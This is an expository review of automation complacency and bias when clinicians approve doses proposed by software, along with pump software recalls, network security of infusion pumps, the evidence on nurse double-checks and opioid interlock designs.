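Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a patient's feeding stopped ten minutes ago, but the software still has the old feeding rate and proposes 6 units of insulin per hour. A complacent nurse accepts the dose without looking at the feeding pump. A nurse with automation bias sees that the feeding has stopped but accepts the dose anyway, assuming the software has accounted for the change. The patient gets too much insulin in both cases, but a reminder to look at the feeding pump would help only the first nurse.

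Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Experts are prone to both, and simple practice does not cure complacency. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second person who checks a dose may make the same mistake as the first.

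Reliable software makes complacency more likely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) note in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that high accuracy also increases automation bias.

A more accurate algorithm can let fewer wrong doses reach patients even if nurses catch a smaller share of its errors. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and nurses catch half, five wrong doses reach patients. If a better algorithm makes one error per 1,000 proposals and nurses catch only a tenth of those errors, an average of 0.9 wrong doses per 1,000 proposals reach patients.

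Workload has a clearer link to complacency than to bias. Lyell and colleagues point out that bias has appeared in some experiments with only one task, although many researchers thought that it, like complacency, required several simultaneous tasks. Bias may depend more on how hard the advice is to verify. Time pressure probably worsens both problems, since a nurse with 20 seconds cannot check much, but none of the dosing experiments below varied the time available.

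### Medical students and faulty drug alerts

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one dangerous order, such as a harmful dose or a drug that interacted badly with another. In three cases, the software warned about the dangerous order. In three others, it warned about a safe drug instead. The remaining three cases had no warnings.

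| Software | Missed the dangerous order | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed 58% more errors with faulty software than with none. The article gives the increase as 28.7%, but that is the difference in percentage points.

The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check a drug reference built into the system. Most students opened it. In a third of the cases, the experiment interrupted students while they were viewing the reference, and when the software was faulty, this happened to 116 of the 120. Of those 116, 79% still missed the dangerous order and 59% left out the safe drug. Some may have looked up the wrong drug. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice after seeing everything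 they needed to reject it, an effect called "looking but not seeing".

Neither interruptions nor longer drug lists made a clear difference to the error rates. This is weak evidence that busy nurses would cope equally well, because the students had plenty of time and their half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so they could see where they had left off. The longer lists were also hardly any harder, since students without software missed 46% of the errors in simple cases and 48% in complex ones.

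The experiment resembles dose approval only loosely. The students had little experience, no real patient was at risk, and the software checked orders instead of proposing doses. Students who obeyed a false warning left a drug out, which may feel safer than giving more of one. The missed errors resemble a different problem at the pump: a nurse waits for the next proposal and does not notice that the patient already needs a change.

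### Intensive care physicians and unsafe doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, came much closer to the bedside. They put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and went through the same steps for each one:

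1. The physician assessed the patient and chose a fluid rate and a norepinephrine rate for the next hour.
2. The physician rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
3. A screen showed recommended doses with four kinds of explanation.
4. The physician answered the same questions again, then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them.

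The researchers invented all six recommendations. Two were unsafe because they were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One of these was a large increase in norepinephrine for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. At a pump, such a request protects the patient only if the unsafe dose does not start before the senior colleague answers.

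A ward could not work with physicians who stop 29% of safe proposals. If 1% of proposals were unsafe, then out of every 1,000 proposals, physicians with these rates would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Clinicians who routinely use dosing software refuse far fewer proposals. In the study by Blaha and colleagues, staff refused 0.4% of proposed insulin rates.

People who rarely refuse a proposal will usually miss more errors. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, gives a rough idea of how many. In the model, proposals vary in how suspicious they look, unsafe ones look more suspicious on average, and the clinician stops any proposal above a certain threshold. If the physicians in the Festor experiment kept the same ability to tell safe from unsafe doses but raised their threshold until they stopped only 0.4% of the safe ones, they would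 stop about 13% of the unsafe ones. This assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for safe and unsafe doses, and errors in insulin rates may be easier or harder to spot than errors in sepsis treatment. The 13% therefore only illustrates why the 83% may not carry over to routine use.

Wrong advice can also influence a physician who rejects it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as:

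influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A physician who first chose 0.10 mcg/kg/min of norepinephrine, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.18 would have moved a fifth of the way to the recommendation, an influence of 0.2. Influence did not clearly differ between safe and unsafe recommendations. Norepinephrine doses moved by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones, but fluid rates moved by 40 ml/h after unsafe recommendations and 80 ml/h after safe ones. At a pump, a physician could reject a dangerous proposal, enter a different rate and still give too much. However, the physicians whom unsafe recommendations influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion.

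Each physician had two unsafe cases. In one of them, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

### Where the physicians looked

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the recommendation received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommended dose, not on the explanations below or beside it.

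Physicians did not look at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues found no sign that the physicians were trying to work out why the advice was wrong. But the physicians had examined the patient and chosen a dose only minutes earlier, so they may not have needed to look again.

Each case took an average of 5.4 minutes, with no time pressure. At that pace, a nurse who received 24 approval requests in a 12-hour shift would spend more than two hours on them. The 83% therefore comes from a much more thorough review than a ward could manage for every dose change.

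The physicians also had unusual reasons to be suspicious, because a third of the recommendations were unsafe and the researchers had told them that nobody had tested the software on patients in real time. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that physicians in intensive care normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the rate to the nurse. The experiment also included no moderately wrong doses. A pump's hard limits can block many extreme doses, so a clinician's check matters most for errors within those limits.

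*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each chose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 written patient cases. For each case, the doctors saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, a dose from an algorithm, or the algorithm's dose with an explanation.

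| Advice | Average shift in fluid (ml/h) | Average shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Algorithm's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| Algorithm's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are relative to doctors who saw no advice, and only the shifts with the algorithm were statistically significant. Doctors' years of experience and attitudes to artificial intelligence made little difference to how closely they followed the algorithm. The researchers did not deliberately include unsafe doses, and the best dose for these patients is unknown, so the experiment shows that advice changes doses but not whether it improves them.

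### Wrong advice about diagnoses

Studies of diagnosis suggest that clinicians are much worse at rejecting advice that is wrong but plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how artificial intelligence affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new artificial intelligence product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

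*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on artificial intelligence, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given correct suggestions for all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

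The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The design therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that automation bias caused the whole drop.

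*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites another experiment that did include a baseline without advice. In this simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely. That is impossible if baseline accuracy was above 10%, so the figure is probably an odds ratio.

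Physicians do not always follow software, however. Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, showed 12 general practitioners and 12 specialists treatment recommendations that departed from clinical guidelines. The physicians often found them reasonable but did not routinely follow them. When the software recommended stopping insulin, for example, many preferred to reduce it gradually or keep it. They also saw the guideline's recommendation and could compare the two, which a nurse who sees only a proposed rate cannot do.

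*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in routine care, checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A computer classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence that physicians in that setting weren't copying wholesale, but physicians can write their own notes and still miss an error in the advice.

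### What an acceptance rate can prove

A hospital can count how many proposals its clinicians accept much more easily than it can run a planted-error experiment. Clinicians cannot have caught more errors than the number of proposals they refused. If a share *e* of *N* proposals is wrong and clinicians refuse *R* proposals, then:

wrong proposals accepted ≥ *eN* − *R*

Staff in the Blaha study refused 118 of 30,332 proposed insulin rates. If 1% of the proposals had been wrong, a purely hypothetical figure, there would have been about 303 wrong proposals. Staff would have accepted at least 185 of them even if every refusal had been correct, and all 303 if every refusal had been a mistake. The minimum is the number of wrong proposals minus the number of refusals, so it is useful only when that difference is positive.

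| Assumed share wrong | Wrong proposals | Fewest accepted | Most accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.39% | 118 | 0 | 118 |
| 1% | 303 | 185 | 303 |
| 5% | 1,517 | 1,399 | 1,517 |

If no more than 0.39% of the proposals were wrong, staff could have caught every error. Near-total acceptance may therefore mean that the algorithm was almost always right. The low rate of severe hypoglycemia offers some support for this. But a slightly wrong infusion rate often does no visible harm before the next blood sample allows a correction, so errors could have been more common than the patients' results suggest.

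The calculation also needs a definition of "wrong". A rate of 6.4 units per hour when 6.0 would have been ideal hardly counts as an error, while 15 when the patient needs 5 clearly does. To estimate the error share, a hospital could have experts review the cases behind a random sample of accepted proposals without telling them what the software had proposed. The experts would probably disagree about many of the moderate cases.

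A low acceptance rate proves even less about missed errors. In the French fluid trial, anesthesiologists refused 40 of 205 proposed boluses. If more than 40 proposals (19.5%) were wrong, they must have accepted at least one wrong proposal. Otherwise, based on these counts alone, they could have caught every wrong proposal or refused 40 good ones.

### Comparing 99.6% with 80%

It is tempting to conclude that the anesthesiologists, who accepted 80% of proposed boluses, checked more carefully than the staff who accepted 99.6% of proposed insulin rates. The two studies differ in too many other ways:

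| | Insulin rates | Fluid boluses |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | Mostly nurses | Senior anesthesiologists |
| Experience with the system | Already in routine use | New to it |
| Number of proposals | 30,332 | 205 |
| Choice | Accept or change a continuous rate | Accept or refuse a small bolus |
| Main measurement | Blood glucose, entered by hand | Pulse signal, read continuously |
| Role of acceptance | Recorded along with glucose results | Main outcome of the trial |

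The signals probably matter most, because most of the refused boluses involved poor or misleading signals. A nurse who has just measured a patient's glucose rarely has a similar reason to distrust the number, though she may have entered it incorrectly.

Differences in experience and the minor consequences of refusing such a small bolus probably widened the gap. The anesthesiologists may still have been more attentive, especially since they knew researchers were counting their answers, but the acceptance rates cannot show whether they were.

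### Explanations

An explanation might help a clinician see why a proposed dose is wrong. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that people are more likely to become complacent when they get no explanation of what a system is doing.

Experiments with clinicians are less encouraging. In the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, showing doctors a list of the patient data that had most influenced the algorithm had no clear effect on the doses they chose. Some doctors said that the listed factors made no physiological sense. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes an experiment that combined correct and incorrect antidepressant recommendations with various explanations. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the incorrect recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping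 and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can even increase trust in wrong advice.

The eye-tracking results are less decisive. Physicians fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to show whether this difference was real. The physicians rated the explanations useful overall, averaging 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not match how much they looked at it. A manufacturer should therefore not rely on a satisfaction survey to show that explanations improve safety.

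An explanation probably helps more if it gives the nurse facts she can check. A statement that glucose was the most important factor does not, but "Glucose 12.5 mmol/L at 14:10, feeding at 60 ml/h" lets her see at once if the feeding has stopped or the result belongs to another patient. Lyell and colleagues consider such verification the key to avoiding automation bias, but report that prompts to verify have had little success.

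### Displayed uncertainty

Software could also display a confidence estimate with each proposal, so that clinicians check the doubtful ones more carefully. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes one such display, for pharmacists checking whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. Some of them saw a graph of the software's probabilities beside its verdict. The pharmacists could also compare the pills with a reference picture. Nurses would have more trouble acting on a low-confidence warning about an insulin rate, because they have no such picture to check it against.

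The Festor experiment included something similar among its four explanations, a description of how much better the algorithm rated its recommended dose than the alternatives. A small difference would suggest that the choice was close. This explanation did not attract clearly more attention when the dose was unsafe. All four explanations appeared together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of this one.

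Displayed uncertainty has a more basic weakness, because software can report high confidence in a wrong dose. Space GlucoseControl had proposed its longest sampling interval, an indirect sign of confidence, just before the severe hypoglycemia that Amrein and colleagues describe. A "high confidence" display would probably have made the nurse less likely to take the early sample that revealed the fall in glucose. Uncertainty estimates are more useful for problems the software can detect, such as a noisy signal or a patient unlike those in its data.

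### The clinician's own dose first

Clinicians who choose a dose before seeing the proposal have something to compare it with. The physicians in the Festor experiment did this every time, which may be one reason they stopped so many unsafe doses. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw the recommendation first, so it did not measure how much choosing a dose first helped.

Physicians who had committed to a dose still changed it in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. Some of those changes were probably improvements, since the software can help only if physicians sometimes reconsider their doses.

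The main objection is that clinicians often disagree even when nobody has made an error. The physicians in the Festor experiment chose very different doses for the same patient, and diabetes specialists adjusting pump settings fully agreed on the direction of a change less than half the time. If a nurse had to resolve every difference between her dose and the proposed one, she would spend most of her effort on harmless disagreements. She would also have to do the error-prone calculation the software was meant to spare her.

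A hospital could limit the extra work by asking the nurse for an independent dose only when the proposed change is large, such as a doubling of the rate. For smaller changes, the nurse could predict only whether the rate should rise, fall or stay the same. That takes a few seconds and would expose a proposal in the wrong direction, but not one in the right direction that was much too large.

### Planted test cases

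Airports and factories sometimes test inspectors by inserting fake threats or defects, and a hospital could do the same with dose proposals. The software would occasionally show a wrong rate, record the nurse's answer, tell her it was a test and then show the real proposal. The pump must never receive the test rate, and a software fault that sent it could be dangerous. A simulator would remove that risk, but nurses would know they were taking a test.

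The evidence that planted errors keep people alert is mixed. People detect more failures when a system fails more often, but Lyell and colleagues report that exposing people to automation failures has had little success as a remedy. In their own study, half of the cases with warnings had faulty ones, and the students still followed most of the faulty warnings. However, the students did not find out after each case that they had been wrong, and immediate feedback might work better.

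A second use of planted cases, measuring the share of errors that nurses catch, is easier to defend because an acceptance rate cannot measure this. If one in 100 proposals were a test and a nurse answered 12 proposals per shift, she would see a test about once every eight shifts. A unit would need 6,000 proposals, or 500 nurse shifts, to collect 60 tests. If nurses caught 50 of the 60, the estimated catch rate would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 91%. That is precise enough for a unit to judge whether its approval step works, if the planted errors resemble the software's real ones.

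### Training

General warnings about automation seem to have little effect. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The students in the Lyell experiment ignored or misapplied explicit advice to double-check, and errors planted in ChatGPT's output still misled the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of training. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the damage.

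Festor and colleagues are more optimistic about a short briefing on a system's benefits and limitations and on the legal position. They suggest it could have kept the two junior physicians from giving in to the nurse, but they did not test this.

Training on specific failures looks more promising than telling clinicians to be careful. For example, a nurse giving insulin can learn which drugs the algorithm does not account for. The French trial's list of valid reasons for refusing a bolus may have helped similarly, since it covered what anesthesiologists should look for and how to respond. But the trial had no comparison group without the list, and senior anesthesiologists would probably have recognized many of these problems anyway.

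## Failures between approval and delivery, and second checks

Even when a nurse approves the right dose, the patient may receive a different one. The instruction may arrive late, go to another patient's pump or never arrive, and the pump or its tubing may also fail. Many hospitals have a second nurse repeat the check for high-risk drugs, although the evidence that this helps is weak. For opioids, a second device can monitor the patient's breathing and stop the pump if it detects a problem.

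### Old requests and missing records

In February 2025, Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD) warned hospitals about the software that links its Alaris pumps to the record system. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, programming requests could pile up during a delay and load after they were out of date, with a different rate, dose or volume from the current infusion. A nurse who accepted one could give too much or too little. BD had no reports of injuries. It told users to check every prefilled value before pressing start and offered a software update.

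A nurse can mistake an old request for a current one. Suppose she accepts 7.2 ml/h of propofol, the request stalls, and she types in the rate herself. Forty minutes later the patient is too deeply sedated, and she approves a cut to 4.8 ml/h. If the stalled request then appears on the pump, she may confirm it because she remembers approving that rate. Numbering the requests would be safer than relying on her memory, because the pump could reject any request older than the last one it carried out.

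Data can also arrive late or go missing on the way back from the pump. An FDA recall entry for Smiths Medical's Medfusion 4000 syringe pump describes delays in notifying the record system that an infusion had started. A 2022 recall of the Medfusion 3500 and 4000 listed eight software problems, according to the FDA. One could erase the pump's count of the volume delivered, and another could keep a certain type of infusion running after a system failure. That recall covered more than 118,000 pumps, with at least seven serious injuries and one death, according to the American Hospital Association's *Recalled infusion pumps may cause serious injury* (2022). Dosing software that subtracts the insulin still active in the body would propose too much insulin if its data lacked the last hour's delivery.

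### The wrong pump, or no connection

Software must link each pump to the right patient. If staff move a patient to another bed and the old pump stays linked to her record, a nurse could approve an insulin rate that is correct for her but is delivered to the pump's next patient. The drug library would not flag the error, because the rate is ordinary. Scanning the patient's wristband and the pump before each change reduces this risk. Nyagudi (2016), in *Clinical Informatics*, points out that radio tags could be worse than barcodes here because a nearby pump might pick up the signal, though he gives no example of this happening.

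When a connection fails, the bedside computer may show a new rate as accepted while the pump continues at the old one. The screen should therefore show the rate the pump reports separately from the rate the nurse approved.

Resending an instruction can also cause an error. Suppose the software tells a pump running at 4.8 ml/h to increase its rate by 2.4 ml/h, and the pump does so but its reply is lost. If the software sends the instruction again, the pump goes to 9.6 ml/h. An instruction to run at 7.2 ml/h is safe to repeat because it sets the rate instead of adding to it.

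### The Ivenix corrections

Three FDA notices from 2026 concern the Ivenix large-volume pump, made by Fresenius Kabi. *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, from February, describes two faults in software version 5.10.1 and earlier. The pump could miscalculate its remaining battery power and shut down without the usual series of warnings. It could also freeze if a user entered a rate above the drug library's limits with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and then pressed "Back" or "OK". Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries. It told hospitals to install version 5.10.2 and to replace the batteries in any pump with a battery health of 70% or less.

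Version 5.10.2 introduced a new battery fault. According to the FDA's July *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump could report a false battery health, typically 69%, sound an alarm and shut down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in. The false value is just below the replacement threshold, so a hospital following the earlier instructions could have replaced good batteries. Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries from the fault. The company advised keeping the pumps plugged in until another update, expected that month, and having a registered nurse accompany patients on critical or short-acting drugs during transport.

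The third notice, also titled *Infusion Pump Correction*, concerns a cable that could come loose inside a pump after a drop or jolt, often without visible damage. The touchscreen could then register random touches or ignore real ones. There were two serious injuries. The FDA mentions interrupted and delayed treatment but not doses approved by random touches. Even so, a system that requires clinicians to confirm dose changes should not let a single tap on such a screen approve a large increase.

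MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that Fresenius Kabi had already received an FDA warning letter about the Ivenix pump in 2024. Checking whether a proposed dose was right would not have revealed any of the four faults in these notices.

### When the screen is right and the flow is wrong

BD has also found that its Alaris pump is less accurate with some tubing sets than the company had stated, and the FDA has published and updated an alert. Newsroom America's *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) reports that the errors are most common at rates below 1 ml/h and with single doses of 5 ml or less. Filters, valves and very narrow tubing contribute to the errors. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August 2026, but the FDA warns that users may not recognize the pump as the cause when a patient's condition changes.

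Suppose a patient needs 0.8 ml/h of a drug and the tubing delivers 20% less than the pump's screen shows. The dosing software detects a weak response and raises the rate until the screen shows 1.0 ml/h, which delivers the right amount. If a nurse then replaces the tubing with an accurate set, the patient gets 25% too much even though the rate on the screen hasn't changed.

### Unauthorized commands

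A pump that accepts instructions over a network could also accept them from an unauthorized user. In 2015, the FDA advised hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq pump because such a user could have changed its dose through the hospital network. In 2019, it warned patients about certain Medtronic insulin pumps for a similar reason. The FDA knew of no patient harmed in either case.

The usual protections are to have the pump verify who sent each command, to encrypt the connection, to keep pumps on a separate part of the network and to install security updates promptly. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security weaknesses. Hard limits stored in the pump are a useful last defense if a network command cannot change them.

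Disconnecting a pump removes the network risk but adds manual work. Hospitals that disconnected their Symbiq pumps had to update the drug libraries by hand, and nurses would have to type every rate into a disconnected pump.

### Wrong-field errors

Typing errors are the original reason for having a second nurse check the pump. One such error, entering the flow rate in the dose field or the reverse, was on the 2019 list of top technology hazards from ECRI, a US patient safety organization. In one of ECRI's cases, a physician in training thought a patient was receiving 30 mcg/kg/min of propofol, but the pump was running at 30 ml/h, or 87 mcg/kg/min. The patient's blood pressure fell, and they needed norepinephrine.

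The same slip can reverse an approved change. If a nurse accepts an increase from 4.8 to 7.2 ml/h for the 80 kg patient but types 7.2 into the dose field, the pump delivers 7.2 mcg/kg/min, or about 3.5 ml/h. The patient gets less than before, and the error goes undetected because 7.2 mcg/kg/min is within the dose limits.

ECRI recommends comparing both numbers on the pump with the record, because one of them will not match after a wrong-field error. It prefers autoprogramming and, where that is not available, suggests an independent check by a second nurse for selected high-risk drugs.

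### Nyagudi's two-operator rule

Nyagudi proposed building the second check into the pump. Two operators would enter the settings separately, and the pump would act only if the entries agreed. If each operator makes one error in *N* entries, he calculated, the chance that both are wrong is 1/*N* × 1/*N*. He acknowledged that this is valid only if their errors are independent.

The general formula is:

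errors that pass = share the first person misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two nurses each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second nurse misses 10% of the errors the first missed, so 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of all errors pass both checks. If their misses are correlated and the second nurse misses half of the errors the first missed, 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% pass.

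The two nurses tend to make the same errors because they work from the same information. If the patient's recorded weight is wrong, both will enter the wrong weight. Separate entry works better against random slips, since both nurses would have to type the same wrong number. But if each nurse mistypes 10% of entries, the two entries would differ about 19% of the time and the pump would reject them, so a patient who urgently needs norepinephrine would have to wait while the nurses tried again.

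Parts of Nyagudi's plan weaken the independence between operators that it relies on. He suggests that a "Commanding Nurse" read the settings aloud to the two nurses who enter them. If she reads 15 as 50, both will type 50 and the pump will accept it. He also imagines a more intelligent pump that could act on its own suggestion without approval unless both operators agreed to abort. If each operator independently recognized 90% of dangerous suggestions, together they would stop only 81%, fewer than either would alone. Requiring two people to start a risky infusion and letting either one stop it is safer.

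Nyagudi did not test the rule. It is also the wrong check for algorithm-proposed doses, because two nurses who copy 7.2 from the same screen will agree whether or not 7.2 is the right rate for the patient.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no clear effect, and one measured only how often nurses double-checked. No study measured harm to patients.

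The good-quality study with no clear effect, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), was a simulation. A third of the nurse pairs assigned to double-check caught a planted dose error, compared with 9% of those assigned to a single check. The comparison is imperfect because the single-check group was giving a different drug.

In practice, the second check is rarely independent. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) reports that her team observed more than 5,100 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of them, but only 1% of those checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information during the check. Double-checking as the nurses practiced it was not associated with fewer or less serious errors.

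Westbrook's team then ran a randomized simulation with 82 nurses to test properly independent checks. Pairs caught 77.7% of the planted errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses working alone. Westbrook also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone, but that figure seems to refer to the individual nurse, who tries less hard when someone else will also check.

These results also show how far real checks are from being independent. A nurse alone missed 33.7% of errors. Two nurses checking independently, each with that miss rate, would both have missed about 11%, but the pairs missed 22.3%. If the first nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse alone, the second missed about two-thirds of those, more than the 50% in the earlier example.

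The benefit also varied with experience. Experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors in pairs and 63.2% alone. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs caught 67.0% and single nurses 73.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A second nurse can check a step that contains a mistake and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff could still have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. Mistakes in calculating infusion rates or programming pumps were few but accounted for 23% of the clinically severe errors.

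*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses often skip the second check or do it superficially because of interruptions, heavy workloads or the lack of a free colleague. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems made nurses more likely to do the checks, but the evaluations were limited, and more signed checks would not necessarily mean more errors caught.

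### Whether to keep the second nurse

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She cites a US pediatric intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths among 4,417 children. This is reassuring about common errors, but fatal pump errors are so rare that even a unit of this size could easily miss an increase.

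ISMP defends selective use of independent double checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, its reply to the review by Koyama and colleagues. An article on ECRI's website also favors selective use but concedes that hospitals often adopt double checks as a quick fix for a poor medication system. The two sides both oppose checking everything twice and differ mainly on whether hospitals should still require the check for a short list of drugs.

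Better evidence may come from England, where a five-year program that began in January 2025 is developing a safe way for one nurse to check drugs alone. Its public funder, NIHR (2025), says the plan includes a trial that randomizes groups of staff or wards. The ISRCTN trial registry lists an earlier feasibility study.

Routine double-checking is hardly practical when dose proposals are frequent. Westbrook puts each second check at six to nine minutes. A nurse with two patients, each with hourly proposals, would need 24 checks in a 12-hour shift, taking at least 2 hours 24 minutes of a colleague's time. A second check makes more sense when a nurse starts an infusion, changes the syringe or accepts an unusually large increase.

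### The interlock for painkiller pumps

With patient-controlled analgesia, a patient presses a button for a small dose of an opioid, such as 1 mg of morphine. The pump then does not respond to further presses for a set time, perhaps eight minutes. A physician orders the dose and the interval, and a nurse programs them. The method has a natural safeguard, because a patient who becomes too drowsy stops pressing.

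This safeguard fails if a relative presses the button or if the pump also delivers a continuous background dose. It may also fail if the drug in the syringe is more concentrated than the pump's setting. If the nurse sets the pump to 1 mg/ml but the syringe contains 5 mg/ml, each press delivers 5 mg while the screen shows 1 mg.

An interlock adds a separate monitor that can stop the pump:

1. The monitor measures the patient's breathing, usually from the carbon dioxide in exhaled air, or the oxygen in the blood, with a sensor on the finger.
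2. Software compares the readings with limits that the hospital or a clinician has set, such as fewer than 8 breaths a minute for 30 seconds.
3. If a reading crosses a limit, the pump stops, the button no longer works, and an alarm calls the nurse.
4. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to restart the pump.

Nobody has to approve the stop, and the software cannot restart the pump or raise the dose. Stopping the pump does not remove morphine already in the body, and the drug's effect on breathing can keep growing for 15 minutes or more, so the nurse may still need to support the patient's breathing or give a drug that reverses the opioid.

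If the network is down when the monitor sends a "stop" command, the command doesn't reach the pump and the pump keeps running. In a safer design, the monitor gives the pump permission to run for a short time, such as 60 seconds, and renews it while the patient is breathing well. If the messages stop for any reason, the permission expires and the pump stops. This design suits opioids but would be dangerous for norepinephrine.

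Pajic and colleagues (2014) tested an interlock on computer models of patients. They combined simulation with model checking, which searches every possible state of a simplified system for one that breaks a safety rule. They designed the interlock to remain safe if the network failed. The tests are strong evidence about its logic and timing, but only as far as the models match real patients and sensors.

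### False stops and adoption

Interlocks are harder to get right with real sensors. Overdyk and colleagues (2007) continuously monitored 178 patients who were using patient-controlled analgesia. Breathing fell below 10 breaths a minute for at least three minutes in 41% of them, and blood oxygen saturation fell below 90% for that long in 12%. An interlock with those limits would have stopped the pump for at least 41% of the patients, though very few of them would have come to serious harm if it had kept running.

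Even with a good interlock, most pump stops would be unnecessary, because dangerous episodes are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 patients have one, and the interlock detects 95% of these but also stops the pump for 10% of the other patients. It would stop the pump for about 5 patients in danger and about 100 who were not. Those 100 patients would lose some pain relief during a short interruption, which is acceptable if it prevents a death. But if the pump keeps stopping at night, staff may loosen the limits or patients may take off the sensor.

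Two sensors can reduce either false stops or missed emergencies, depending on how the software combines them. The table assumes that each sensor causes a false stop in 10% of patients and misses 5% of dangerous episodes, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Patients with a false stop | Dangerous episodes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either sensor crosses its limit | 19% | 0.25% |
| Stop only if both do | 1% | 9.75% |

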